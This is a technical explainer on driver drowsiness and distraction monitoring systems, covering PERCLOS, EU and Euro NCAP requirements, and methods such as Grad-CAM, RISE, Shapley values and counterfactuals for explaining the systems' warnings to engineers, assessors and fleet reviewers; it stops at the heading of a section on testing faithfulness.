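# Explaining driver monitoring systems to the engineers who verify them and the people who oversee them

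## What driver monitoring systems do and who needs their outputs explained

A driver monitoring system is a set of sensors and software that infers a driver's state, such as drowsiness or distraction, and triggers a warning or an intervention. Newer systems usually point a small infrared camera at the driver's face from the instrument cluster, the mirror or the windscreen pillar. Many others have no cabin camera. *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025), a review for Britain's vehicle standards agency, identifies Volvo's Driver Alert as the first production system. It used a forward-facing camera to track the car's position in its lane. Systems in many later cars infer fatigue from the steering-wheel angle, often combined with the time of day and the length of the journey. So explaining a drowsiness warning may mean explaining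 the driver's steering corrections rather than anything about their eyes.

British police record fatigue as a factor in 3.3% of fatal collisions and distraction in 6.4%. Deans and colleagues think both figures are almost certainly too low, because investigators struggle to establish either cause after a crash. Camera-based systems are meant to detect fatigue and distraction early, and they use machine learning to classify what the camera records. This makes them hard to check by inspection, because someone who sees the word "drowsy" on a screen can't tell which of many intermediate estimates produced it. Here, an explanation means information about why the model gave a particular output.

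### One drowsiness warning, step by step

The following example is about a van driver on a motorway at two in the morning. The numbers are invented, but the sequence of steps is typical of camera systems. Some manufacturers instead train a single network to go from video to a drowsiness score, with no named steps in between to inspect.

Infrared lamps light the driver's face and the camera records it, perhaps 30 times a second. Low sun can wash the image out, and a hand at the top of the steering wheel can block a camera in the instrument cluster. Whether sunglasses interfere depends on how much light they pass at the camera's wavelength, and their visible tint is a poor guide to that.

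Software then finds the face and places points on the eyelids, the corners of the eyes and the pupils. Thick spectacle frames, a long fringe or heavy mascara can shift those points by a millimetre or two, which is a large error relative to the size of an eye. Under Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), the current rulebook of Europe's main consumer crash-rating programme, systems should work for drivers whose eyes normally open anywhere from 6 to 12 mm. A lid gap of 6 mm means half-closed eyes in one driver and fully open eyes in another, so a system that applies the same fixed limit to every driver will misjudge some of them. Systems usually address this by learning each driver's normal opening during the first minutes of a trip, but the baseline will be poor if the driver is already tired.

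The software uses the eyelid points to estimate how open the eyes are, or to classify them as open or closed (eye-state recognition). It estimates gaze from the pupils and the angle of the head. Euro NCAP distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the head turns towards the target, from "lizard" movements, in which mostly the eyes move. Carsten, Perrier and Jamson (2023), in *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use*, a report for the UK transport department, note that head posture can serve as a fallback for gaze, but a system relying on it gets almost no signal from a lizard glance. When people look down, the upper lid also lowers, so a classifier may label the eye closed.

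A single closed eye means nothing, since everyone blinks. The system therefore accumulates indicators over time. The best known is PERCLOS, the share of time within a set window during which the eyes are mostly closed (commonly, with the lid over at least 80% of the pupil):

PERCLOS = time with eyes mostly closed ÷ time in the window with a valid eye measurement

Suppose the van driver blinks 15 times in a 60-second window, with the eyes mostly closed for 0.2 seconds each time. That makes 3 seconds of closure, or a PERCLOS of 5%. Four additional slow closures of 1.5 seconds each would raise the total to 9 seconds, or 15%. PERCLOS would also be 15% if the driver blinked normally but spent 6 seconds looking down at a delivery screen and the classifier labelled those seconds as closure, so PERCLOS alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

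Over a minute, one continuous 3-second eye closure gives the same 5% closure time as fifteen ordinary blinks, but Euro NCAP counts the long closure as sleep. Systems therefore also track blink measures, such as how long each blink lasts and how slowly the lid reopens, and time long closures separately. For distraction, they track time looking away. A review published by the European Commission defines percentage road centre as the share of a minute in which gaze stays within 8 degrees of the centre of the road. It also defines total eyes-off-road time, for which it found one published threshold of more than two seconds in a six-second window.

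Next the system combines the indicators, sometimes with steering data or the time of day, to estimate the driver's state. Developers have to tune this step against some record of how drowsy people were. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), the EU rule on drowsiness warnings, uses the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate themselves from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). A self-rating every five minutes is a coarse label because drowsiness can change in seconds. If most of the sleepy recordings come from night drives, a model can also learn to detect night instead of drowsiness.

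Finally, the system compares the estimate with a threshold. In the van, the score crosses the threshold at 02:10, a coffee-cup symbol lights up and a chime sounds. Even if the estimate is correct, the warning may come late because the threshold is too high, or not come at all because the driver has switched warnings off. EU law lets drivers silence drowsiness warnings but not disable the system behind them.

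### Missed drowsiness and false alarms

All of these faults lead the system either to miss a drowsy driver or to warn an alert one. Glasses can cause both errors, because the classifier may mistake a reflection on the lens for an open pupil or the lower edge of the frame for a lowered lid. Moving the threshold makes one error less frequent and the other more frequent. Sensitivity is the share of drowsy episodes that triggered a warning, so each missed episode lowers it. The false-alarm rate is the share of alert periods in which a warning sounded.

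Drowsiness is rare compared with ordinary driving, so most drowsiness warnings can be false even when a system is fairly accurate. If drivers are drowsy in 20 of 1,000 ten-minute stretches of driving, a system with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate will give 16 correct warnings and 49 false ones, so about three in four warnings will be wrong. A reviewer sees all 65 warnings but not the 4 missed cases, because a miss generates no alert or explanation. Explanations attached to warnings can therefore help people identify false alarms, but to find missed drowsiness, someone has to check the recordings that produced no warning.

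Silence is also ambiguous because the system may have assessed the driver as alert or had no usable view of the driver's eyes. Euro NCAP requires that the driver be notified within ten seconds if dark sunglasses, a hat or a hand on the wheel stops the system from working.

### What the rules require

The EU drowsiness regulation has applied since 6 July 2022 to passenger and goods vehicles with a top design speed above 70 km/h. The system must warn the driver at level 8 on the Karolinska scale ("sleepy, some effort to keep awake") and may warn at level 7. The regulation makes vehicle behaviour the main evidence of drowsiness and recommends measuring steering input and lane position. It allows physiological measures as an optional addition, so no camera is necessary. It mentions PERCLOS, a measure of eye closure, only as an alternative to self-ratings that manufacturers may use in validation.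 A manufacturer that used PERCLOS to validate a camera system could end up checking an eye-closure detector against eye closure, which would be weak evidence that the system detects sleepiness, although the regulation does require evidence that the substitute matches the Karolinska threshold.

To validate the system, the manufacturer tests it on at least ten people. A warning counts as correct if the self-rating just before or just after it is 7 or higher. A miss is, broadly, a failure to warn when the rating reaches 8 and does not fall back at the next reading. The system passes if its average sensitivity exceeds 40%, or 35% in tests on open roads; a manufacturer can instead show that the lower bound of the 90% confidence interval exceeds 20%. A system can therefore pass while missing more than half of all drowsy episodes. The European Commission justified the low threshold on the grounds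 that the technology was immature. The regulation sets no numerical limit on false alarms. It defines them and requires manufacturers to minimise errors in general, but passing depends only on sensitivity, and a system that warned continuously would have a sensitivity of 100%.

A separate rule, Regulation 2023/2590, covers distraction. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation of 13.7.2023* (2023) requires distraction warnings in new vehicle types from 7 July 2024 and in all new vehicles from 7 July 2026. It covers only long visual distraction, but the Commission plans to add requirements on intermittent glances and cognitive distraction (eyes on the road, mind elsewhere) by July 2027. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) define a zone that lies roughly more than 30 degrees below the driver's eye line and includes the lap, the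 footwell and much of the console. The system must warn the driver once their gaze has stayed in that zone for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds at speeds from 20 km/h up to 50 km/h.

Testers check this with a person who looks at a series of fixed points and waits. By default, that person wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair apart from eyebrows. The system fails if it misses the same point in the first test and both re-tests. As with drowsiness, the spot check counts only missed warnings, although the annexes require a design that minimises false ones. Manufacturers must also declare the system's limitations and supply evidence of its performance within them.

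Euro NCAP's rating is voluntary, as ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026) notes, but manufacturers want high star ratings. Driver monitoring now carries 25 points. Auto Express put the earlier allocation at two, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Euro NCAP rebuilt its whole scoring scheme at the same time. Fifteen of the 25 points go to distraction and phone use. Drowsiness earns two, with half a point for the warning and the rest for a vehicle response such as earlier collision alerts. Microsleep (eyes closed for one to two seconds) and sleep earn two each. Manufacturers must show that the system works for ages from 16–18 up to 80, across all six categories of a standard skin-tone scale, and in light from 1 to 100,000 lux.

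Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), a test driver wearing a randomly chosen accessory on the face or head closes their eyes, and the laboratory times the warnings for microsleep and sleep. This tests eye-state recognition and a timer. For drowsiness, the manufacturer submits a dossier, and Euro NCAP may run its own checks. Drowsiness detection therefore gets the least routine independent testing, although it relies most heavily on learned judgement. Euro NCAP checks for false alarms only during a drive on public roads, when the test driver notes irrelevant warnings. The manufacturer can lose the points for that feature if the problems are serious.

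Similar rules are spreading beyond the EU. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted Regulations 182 on drowsiness and 183 on distraction in March 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29* (2026) gives 20 October 2026 as their expected entry into force.

Neither EU act requires a system to explain an individual warning. Manufacturers must give the approval authority and the technical service, the test organisation that works for it, a description of the inputs, the measures computed from them and the behaviour that triggers a warning. However, the technical service may not pass the list of secondary measures on to the authority. In a drowsiness system, eye-based indicators would normally appear on that list.

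### Who oversees whom

The word "oversight" has two easily confused meanings in this field. One is the driver's supervision of the car's automation. Many new cars can steer and hold their speed while the driver stays responsible, which engineers call Level 2 automation. People are bad at this kind of watching, so a monitoring system checks whether the driver is still doing it. The system has to judge what ISO's *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025) calls driver readiness, the driver's current ability to take over some or all of the driving safely. Carsten and colleagues found that drivers pay less attention with Level 2 automation than without it, and less still when they may take their hands off the wheel.

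But the monitor can also be wrong, so people have to oversee it. In 2023, Carsten and colleagues called its ability to capture inattention "somewhat in doubt". Two years later, the suppliers and fleet operators whom Deans and colleagues interviewed reported great improvement, which is encouraging, but they sell or use the products. The same review found no agreed method for validating the add-on systems common in lorries, and none likely in the next few years.

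Five kinds of reader need explanations for this second kind of oversight. The times in the table are rough orders of magnitude.

| Reader | What they must decide | What they ask | Time available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification engineer | Whether this version meets its requirements | Did the score rise because of the eyelids, or because of something that accompanied drowsiness in the training data? | Days or weeks |
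| Safety assessor | Whether to accept the manufacturer's argument and evidence | Does the evidence cover the drivers, lighting and faults it claims to cover? | Weeks |
| Fleet reviewer | Whether to call the driver, dismiss the alert or pass it on | Is this one real? | Seconds to minutes |
| Driver | Whether to stop | What did the system detect, and do I need a rest? | A second or two on the move |
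| Incident investigator | What contributed to a crash | What did the system compute in the final minutes, and why did it warn or stay silent? | Months |

The fleet reviewer is the main example of an operator, a person who reviews or acts on the system's outputs while it is in service. Deans and colleagues describe add-on systems in which someone reviews the data behind an alert before it reaches the fleet's safety managers. This reviewer usually gets a short clip and a label. The engineer, by contrast, can change an image, run the model again and see how the score changes. An investigator could do the same only if the images survive. The EU rules allow continuous recording only of data that the system needs in order to function, so the investigator may have just a log of warnings.

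### Faithful, plausible, usable

"PERCLOS reached 15% against a limit of 12%" is an explanation of the 02:10 warning in the van. How good it is depends on three properties, and an explanation can have any of them without the others.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model's output depended on. Suppose a heat map over the driver's face marks the eyelids as the reason for the warning. An engineer edits the image so that the eyes are wide open, and the model's score doesn't change. When she removes a reflection from the driver's glasses, the score drops sharply. The heat map was unfaithful because the score depended on the reflection, not the eyelids.

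Plausibility is how reasonable an explanation looks to a person. Most reviewers would accept "The driver yawned twice" as a reason for a drowsiness warning, even if the system had no means of detecting yawns.

Usability is how well an explanation helps its reader do a specific task correctly in the time available. An accurate list of forty input scores won't help a reviewer who has twenty seconds to decide whether to phone the van driver. A video clip with the four slow eye closures marked on a timeline probably will. The same clip may be useless to an engineer who wants to know how the model behaves with other drivers.

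All three properties concern explanations of the model, not of the driver. "He was at the end of a double shift" may explain why the driver was tired, but it doesn't explain why the system warned him. The system may have responded to the six seconds he spent looking down at a delivery screen. In that case its output was right for the wrong reason, and the next driver to check the screen will get the same warning even if wide awake. The reverse mistake is to treat the model's measurement as evidence of what the driver did. If a fleet manager reads "eyes closed for 15% of the last minute" this way, a driver could lose their job over a measurement that may be faulty.

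## Choosing what to explain and by which method

The 02:10 warning in the van has many true explanations. An engineer could plot the driver's eye closures, rank the inputs by their effect on the score, or shade the pixels that mattered in one video frame. Each answers a different question, and most won't help a reader who asked another one. So before choosing a method, a team should write down the reader's question, the part of the processing chain it concerns, the decision it informs and the time available.

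The fleet reviewer has seconds to judge whether the warning was real and whether to phone the driver. The relevant evidence is the minute of eye measurements behind the PERCLOS value. At 30 frames per second, that minute contains 1,800 frames, so a heat map over one frame won't help much. A verification engineer might ask why the eye-state classifier keeps labelling one test driver's open eyes as closed. She has days to decide whether to retrain it, and heat maps over single frames may be a good place to start.

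An explanation of the wrong part of the chain can be faithful and still mislead. If the classifier mistook glances at the delivery screen for eye closure, an explanation of the final drowsiness estimate would correctly show that high PERCLOS raised the score. But because that explanation would start from the PERCLOS value, it would not show the classifier's mistake.

The question should also name the alternative the reader has in mind. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025), which concerns general image recognition, distinguishes asking why a model chose "sports car" from asking why it chose "sports car" over "convertible". These questions need different maps, since a feature both cars share matters only to the first. In driver monitoring, lowered eyelids may explain why the system gave "drowsy" over "alert", but they can't explain why it gave "drowsy" over "looking down", because the lids drop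 in both cases.

Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) review explanation methods for automated driving in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*. They note that developers want transparency for debugging, regulators want it for auditing and certification, and users need explanations that keep their trust in line with what the system can do. They sort the methods by use into five groups, one of which is interpretable design, where engineers build the model so that people can follow it. A team has to choose interpretable design before training, but it can add most other methods to a finished model.

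### Wording a requirement that someone can check

Once the team has its four answers, it can turn them into a requirement, which engineers seem to find hard. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) watched eight practitioners at Daimler Truck try it for Active Side Guard Assist, a lorry safety system. That system doesn't monitor drivers, so the findings are only indirect evidence for systems that do. The participants thought aloud as they worked through three stages, with three established techniques at each. They gathered needs through interviews, brainstorming or task analysis, wrote them up as structured sentences or diagrams, and checked the result through user feedback, walkthroughs or a comparison with the law.

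The first problem was that participants understood the word "explanation" differently depending on their jobs. Brainstorming sessions drifted towards performance and safety, which were more familiar and easier to measure. The written requirements then overlapped with others on transparency and fairness, and participants weren't sure how to test them. The checking stage was meant to find out whether the explanations would help anyone, but many discussions were about whether the sentences were clear. Habiba and colleagues conclude that existing techniques give limited support. The results are preliminary and come from one company. None of the eight participants had more than six years' experience with AI, so some of the confusion may reflect their inexperience rather than the techniques.

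*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation as information that helps a member of a target group understand a particular matter, in a stated context and for a stated goal. It derives an overall requirement and nine more specific ones from this definition. The system must be able to produce the explanation, and readers must be able to follow the explanation's presentation and content. Its timing and scope should be adjustable, and the scope can be local (one output) or global (how the model behaves in general). To meet the requirement called goodness, an explanation must be correct and "measurably help" its reader.

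They also separate the system that explains from the system being explained, and give each its own context. This suits fleet monitoring well because the review software runs in an office minutes after the event, while the camera unit that raised the alert is in a cab on the motorway. A requirement has to specify which system stores the video and the measurements, or the reviewer may find that neither system stored them.

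A driver monitoring team could not use the template as it stands. It contains no numbers, and Leue and colleagues illustrate it with two invented traffic-management scenarios but do not test it on users. They also require every explanation to be deducible from provably correct models of the system, and nobody has such a model of a trained eye-state classifier. A team would have to replace that requirement with a test of whether the explanation matches the classifier's behaviour.

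"The system shall provide understandable explanations of its alerts" is the sort of requirement that no tester can fail. A version for the van's fleet reviewer might read as follows (the numbers are invented):

> When a fleet safety reviewer opens a drowsiness alert, the screen shall, within two seconds, show the PERCLOS value, the limit it crossed, and video of the preceding minute with every eye closure longer than half a second marked. The PERCLOS value shown shall be the one the system compared with the limit. In a trial on recorded alerts whose causes are known, reviewers with 30 seconds per alert shall identify at least 90% of the real alerts and at least 70% of the false ones.

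A tester can check the first sentence with a stopwatch and the second by replaying recordings and comparing the screen with the system's log. The third needs a trial with real reviewers, and establishing what caused each recorded alert takes the most work. The third sentence sets separate targets for real and false alerts because a reviewer could score well on overall accuracy by dismissing every alert unseen. In the earlier example, that reviewer would be right 75% of the time, since 49 of the 65 warnings were false.

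### Showing the measurements

The simplest method is to show the reader the indicators that the system computed, next to their limits, as in the van's PERCLOS explanation. If PERCLOS alone triggers the warning, the whole rule is a comparison:

warn if PERCLOS > limit

The values already exist, so the display takes almost no computation and can run in the vehicle. It needs no access to the network's internals, but the supplier has to log the values.

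Its main weakness is that it treats every measurement as correct, including any downward glances counted as closure. Showing video of the same minute helps, as does showing how much of that minute had a valid eye measurement. When a learned model combines PERCLOS with steering data and the time of day, PERCLOS may be only part of the reason for the warning, in which case a screen that shows it alone overstates its role. When a single network goes straight from video to a score, PERCLOS isn't part of the calculation. A supplier could still compute it separately and print it beside the score, where it would look like an explanation but wouldn't show how the network produced the score.

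### Models that predict named concepts first

A model can also be built so that its intermediate steps have names. One part of the network, g, takes the image x and predicts a short list of concepts c, such as "eyes closed", "head down" and "yawning". A second part, h, computes the drowsiness score y from those concepts and nothing else:

c = g(x), then y = h(c)

The reader sees the concept scores along with the result, and an engineer can overwrite any one of them. If she lowers "eyes closed" from 0.9 to 0.1 and the drowsiness score barely changes, eye closure had little effect on this output.

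Such a model runs at about the same speed as an ordinary one, so it can work in a vehicle. Building it takes more work, because people must decide in advance which concepts matter and label every one of them in the training images. If they leave out "looking down", the model has no separate concept for it and may classify a downward glance as "eyes closed".

The main failure of the method is that a concept score may not measure the concept it is named after. The score labelled "eyes closed" could depend partly on the rim of a pair of glasses. If engineers train the part that predicts the concepts together with the part that uses them, small differences in a concept score can also encode unrelated information, such as whether it was night. A conventional camera pipeline has the same weakness because its eye-state classifier also produces a named concept that a later calculation uses.

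### Heat maps from inside the network: Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM produces a saliency map for a convolutional neural network, the kind that most image classifiers used until recently. Such a network turns the image into a stack of small grids called feature maps, and each grid has high values where some learned pattern appears. To explain the output "eye closed", the software takes these steps:

1. It runs the image through the network and stores the feature maps from a late layer.
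2. It calculates the gradient for every cell, meaning how much the "closed" score would change if the value in that cell rose slightly.
3. It averages the gradients over each feature map to get one weight per map.
4. It adds the maps together using those weights, discards negative values and stretches the result to the size of the image.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of malaria diagnosis from images, gives the weight of feature map k as:

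αₖ = (1 ÷ Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y ÷ ∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here y is the score for the chosen class, Aₖ(i, j) is the value in cell (i, j) of map k, and Z is the number of cells in the map. The heat map is the positive part of Σₖ αₖAₖ.

This is quick because it takes one run forwards through the network and a partial run backwards. It needs access to the model's internals, though, and the software that compiles a network for a small onboard computer usually leaves out the means of computing gradients. That can rule it out in the vehicle even if it is fast enough, in which case an engineer would make the map in the office from the original model.

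Grad-CAM maps are coarse. A common network design reduces an image 224 pixels wide to a 7-by-7 grid, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. In an image of a whole face, one cell can include the eyelid, the spectacle frame and a reflection, and the map doesn't show which of them mattered. Gradients also describe only the effect of small changes. If the score is already close to its maximum, closing the eyelid slightly more doesn't change it, so the method may give the eyelid little weight even though opening the eye would reverse the output. *Beyond Accuracy* mentions this saturation problem and sensitivity to noise. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports second-hand a more worrying failure, in which Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted road edges that an automated-driving model never used.

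### Heat maps from repeated trials: RISE

RISE needs only the ability to feed images into a model and read its score. It covers random parts of the image, records the score, and repeats this thousands of times. Parts that tend to be visible when the score is high come out bright:

S(p) = [1 ÷ (K × E[M])] × Σₖ f(x ⊙ Mₖ) × Mₖ(p)

In this formula, p is a pixel, K is the number of masks, and Mₖ(p) is 1 if mask k leaves p visible and 0 if mask k hides p. The term f(x ⊙ Mₖ) is the model's score for the masked image, and E[M] is the average share of the image left visible. When K is large, S(p) is the average score over the masks that leave p visible.

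Suppose each trial hides half the image, and a classifier's "closed" score averages 0.8 when a patch of eyelid is visible and 0.4 when it is hidden. The eyelid patch gets a value of 0.8. A patch of cheek that makes no difference gets 0.6, the average over all trials. Irrelevant pixels therefore don't score zero, so a reader has to compare regions with each other. Many display tools rescale the colours to span the lowest to highest values, which can make a trivial difference look large.

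The method works on any type of network, but it is slow. In *Beyond aggregate scores*, Florez-Zela (2026) used 4,096 masks per image to explain six compact eye-state models and timed the models on a Jetson Nano, a small computer for embedded use. In 95% of runs, the fastest model processed a pair of eye images within 12.7 milliseconds and the slowest within 64.1 milliseconds. At those speeds, processing 4,096 masked versions of a single eye image would take about 26 seconds on the fastest model and more than two minutes on the slowest. Explaining every frame of one eye in the minute of video used to calculate a PERCLOS value would take the fastest model 13 hours.

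RISE also tests the model on images unlike any it will receive on the road. An eye with random patches missing may get an unusual score because the image itself is unusual, and the map will mix that effect with the one the engineer cares about. The map also depends on which random masks are used. When Florez-Zela repeated the procedure with new sets of masks, the maps agreed only moderately.

### Shapley values and the interaction they hide

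Heat maps suit images. For measured inputs such as PERCLOS, head position and steering corrections, the usual attribution is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and was designed to divide a joint payoff fairly among players. In this setting the inputs are the players and the payoff is the rise in the score. *The Evolving Security of the Internet of Vehicles*, a survey of vehicle network security, describes the Shapley value of an input as its average marginal contribution over all possible subsets of the inputs. Written out, it is:

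φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and S ranges over every set of inputs that excludes input i. The term v(S) is the model's score when the inputs in S have their actual values and all others are set to reference values, such as those of an ordinary alert driver. The second bracket is the change in score from adding input i to S. The first bracket weights that change by the share of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

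With two inputs this is easy to do by hand. Take an invented model that gives these drowsiness scores:

| Cues present | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.10 |
| High PERCLOS only | 0.50 |
| Head down only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.90 |

If PERCLOS comes first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.50, a contribution of 0.40. If it comes after the lowered head, it raises the score from 0.20 to 0.90, a contribution of 0.70, so its average contribution is 0.55. Head position contributes 0.10 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so its average is 0.25. The two averages add up to 0.80, the total rise from 0.10 to 0.90.

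People like the method partly because the sum always works out, but its results don't show when cues interact. If the cues acted independently, the score with both present would be 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.60. The model gives 0.90. The other 0.30 appears only when the eyes are mostly closed and the head is down. The method splits it evenly, adding 0.15 to each cue, so a reader sees only "PERCLOS 0.55, head position 0.25".

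Suppose a second model gives 0.10 with neither cue, 0.65 with high PERCLOS only, 0.35 with the head down only, and 0.90 with both. Here PERCLOS always adds 0.55 and head position always adds 0.25, so the Shapley values are identical to those of the first model. If the warning threshold is 0.60, a driver whose eyes keep closing while his head stays upright gets a warning from the second model (0.65) but not from the first (0.50). An engineer with only the Shapley values would miss this dangerous difference. To reveal it, she can print all four scores when there are two cues. With more cues, she can calculate the interaction for the pairs she is worried about and report it separately.

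The number of combinations doubles with every input. Ten inputs give 1,024 combinations to score and twenty give more than a million, so SHAP, the best-known software for this calculation, usually relies on approximations. A small model with five indicators needs only 32 runs, which a vehicle's computer could manage easily. Like RISE, the general version of SHAP needs access only to the model's inputs and outputs.

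The results also depend on the reference values. If the "ordinary driver" has a PERCLOS of 10% instead of 5%, the same reading of 15% will usually get less credit. Some combinations can't occur in practice, such as a high PERCLOS with no long or frequent closures, and the model's score for them may mean very little. LIME, a related method, fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs for many small variations of one input, and this sum has no term for an interaction either.

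### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual answers the question of what would have had to be different. In *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection*, a medical review, it is the smallest change to an image that would reverse the model's decision. For a warning that sounds when the score f(x) exceeds a threshold T, the search is for an altered input x′ that solves:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≤ T

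Here d measures how far the altered input is from the original. The van driver's eyes were mostly closed for 9 seconds of the minute, including four slow closures of 1.5 seconds each. With a limit of 12%, the system gives no warning up to 7.2 seconds. Removing one slow closure leaves 7.5 seconds, which is still over the limit, and removing two leaves 6 seconds, or 10%. So the counterfactual is "with two fewer slow closures, there would have been no warning". A reviewer can understand that at once, and it also shows that the warning didn't depend on a single slow closure.

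For a few indicators, the search is trivial and could run in the vehicle. Images are much harder because the software may have to try hundreds of edits, often using a second network to generate realistic faces, so that search is done in the office. Trial and error requires only the model's score, but access to the model's gradients makes the search faster.

If closeness is measured pixel by pixel, the closest image that flips an eye-state classifier's output may differ from the original only by noise too faint to see. Such an image reveals a weakness in the classifier but doesn't show how the eyelids affect its output. A realistic edit that opens the driver's eyes might also change the reflection on the glasses, so the engineer can't tell which change moved the score. There are also usually several counterfactuals to choose from. For example, either shorter or fewer eye closures would have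 prevented the van's warning.

The medical review argues more broadly for counterfactual and concept-based methods because they probe what determines the decision, while attribution reveals only where a model attends. This contrast is a bit too sharp, since RISE and Shapley values also change the input and measure the effect. But a map of bright regions doesn't show what about a region mattered. A bright patch over the eye could mean that the model responded to the lid, the lashes or a reflection.

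### Getting access to a model

All trial-and-error methods require access to the system's score. A fleet that buys a sealed unit may get only warnings from it, and a missing warning does not show how close the score came to the threshold. The fleet could still play altered video to the camera and see whether the unit gives a warning, but it could not compute a faithful Shapley value or RISE map without the supplier's help. Purchasers who want explanations would benefit from a contract that gives them access to scores and logged indicators.

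Time is the other constraint. A camera running at 30 frames per second leaves about 33 milliseconds per frame, and only two of the six models that Florez-Zela timed could classify a pair of eyes that fast. Even on the fastest model, RISE would have to run almost 800 times faster to keep up. However, the system doesn't need to explain every frame. It can show indicators in the cab and, if privacy rules allow it to keep images, save the relevant frames when a warning sounds so that an office computer can produce the heat maps later.

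### What published studies have applied

Researchers have mostly used heat maps to explain driver monitoring models, and they have mostly judged those maps by eye. An early example, *Explaining Deep Learning-Based Driver Models* (Sesmero Lorente, Magán Lopez and colleagues, 2021), examined one network that classified a driver's emotion and another that recognised activities such as drinking or texting. It used XRAI, which needs access to the model's gradients. XRAI divides the image into regions at six scales. It then adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, once starting from black and once from white, and totals the result for each region. The user can then display, say, the most important 10% of the picture.

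The activity network was right on 97% of 2,000 frames from the dataset used to train it, but on only 39% of 200 new photographs of seven people. The XRAI maps suggested why. In one sequence, a man had finished checking his navigation device and gone back to normal driving, but the network still labelled him as checking it. The map highlighted the light, his face and a building outside the window. The new photographs exposed the failure and the maps only supplied a theory about its cause, although Sesmero Lorente and colleagues called XRAI an excellent way to validate a model. They could have tested the theory by blanking out the window and running the network again, but they report no such test.

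In 2025, the same university group turned to drowsiness in *Analyzing Model Behavior for Driver Emotion Recognition and Drowsiness Detection* (Caballero García-Alcaide, Sesmero and colleagues). They trained twelve networks on video frames of 60 people who were either alert or drowsy, though none of them was driving. They used a subject-disjoint split, so no one appeared in both the training and test sets. The network they chose reached 68% accuracy on the six test subjects. Another reached 72%, but mainly by classifying most images as "awake".

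On correct predictions, the XRAI maps usually highlighted the eyes. But the chosen network often labelled people with glasses as drowsy, and in those images the maps gave most weight to the edges of the glasses. This is a useful lead on a fault that would affect real drivers and that an accuracy figure wouldn't reveal, but Caballero García-Alcaide and colleagues only inspected the maps and didn't test them, for example by digitally removing the frames. They also counted it in their emotion network's favour that its maps matched the regions a person would use. That match is evidence that the maps are plausible, but work reviewed in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a breast MRI study, has found that visual inspection can't establish faithfulness.

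*Real-time driver drowsiness detection using transformer architectures* (Hassan, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports 99.15% accuracy at telling open eyes from closed ones and uses class activation maps, a relative of Grad-CAM, to interpret the model. It shows one map of an open eye and one of a closed eye, both bright around the eye, and presents these as proof that the model relies on the right features. Two images are too few to prove that, and in a picture cropped to an eye, almost any map will be bright somewhere near the eye.

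Other work on drowsiness and fatigue follows a similar pattern. Utami and Yohannes (2026), in *Fatigue Detection Based on Facial Expressions Using ResNet50 with Grad-CAM Visualization*, apply Grad-CAM to a classifier of tired faces. *ID3RSNet* describes a model that detects drowsiness from a single channel of brain activity, with activation maps over the signal. The paper justifies the maps partly on the grounds that they pick out patterns neurophysiologists already know. Again, this makes the maps plausible, but the model could be responding to something else that occurs at the same moments.

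Among these driver monitoring studies, only Florez-Zela's clearly tested its maps, by removing the regions they ranked highest and measuring how far the model's score fell. In a neighbouring field, *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models* studies models that infer gaze from the small voltages produced by eye movements. It compares the rankings from SHAP and LIME and adds a check based on shuffling the features. The check is more informative than the comparison, because two methods can agree and both be wrong.

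The four camera studies that explain eye state, drowsiness or activity are also limited because their maps explain the label on a single image, while a drowsiness warning depends on what happened over a minute or so. In the study by Caballero García-Alcaide and colleagues, many of the "drowsy" frames that the network called "awake" showed people with open eyes and no sign of tiredness, because every frame had been given the label of its video. A heat map over one of those frames could not have explained drowsiness, since the evidence for it was in other frames.

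Driver monitoring also produces gaze maps, which are heat maps of where the driver looked and don't explain the model. On a screen they can look identical to saliency maps, which show which parts of an input affected a model's output. *Interpretable Modeling of Driver Attention Shifts with a Vision-Language Model* (2025) points out that a gaze map alone doesn't identify the hazard the driver was watching or why their attention moved, and tries to describe both in words. Such a description explains the driver's behaviour, not the monitoring system's output.

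The table matches typical questions about the van's warning to methods.

| Reader's question | Suitable method | What it needs | Where it can run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What did the system measure before it warned? | Indicators and limits, with marked video | Logged values and stored video | Vehicle or office |
| How much did each indicator raise the score? | Shapley values, with the score for each combination if there are only a few | Repeated runs of the model that combines the indicators | Vehicle for a handful of indicators, otherwise office |
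| What would have prevented the warning? | Counterfactual on the indicators | The rule or repeated runs of the model | Vehicle or office |
| Which part of this image made the classifier output "closed"? | Grad-CAM for a quick look, RISE for a slower one without internals | Gradients for Grad-CAM, scores for RISE | Office |
| Did the classifier respond to the eyelid or to the glasses? | Counterfactual image with only one of them changed | Scores and careful image editing | Office |
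| Did the system confuse looking down with closed eyes? | Model with a separate named concept for each | Labels for both concepts before training | Vehicle |
| Was the driver really asleep? | None of these; examine the video and other evidence about the driver | Evidence from outside the model | Office |

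## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model

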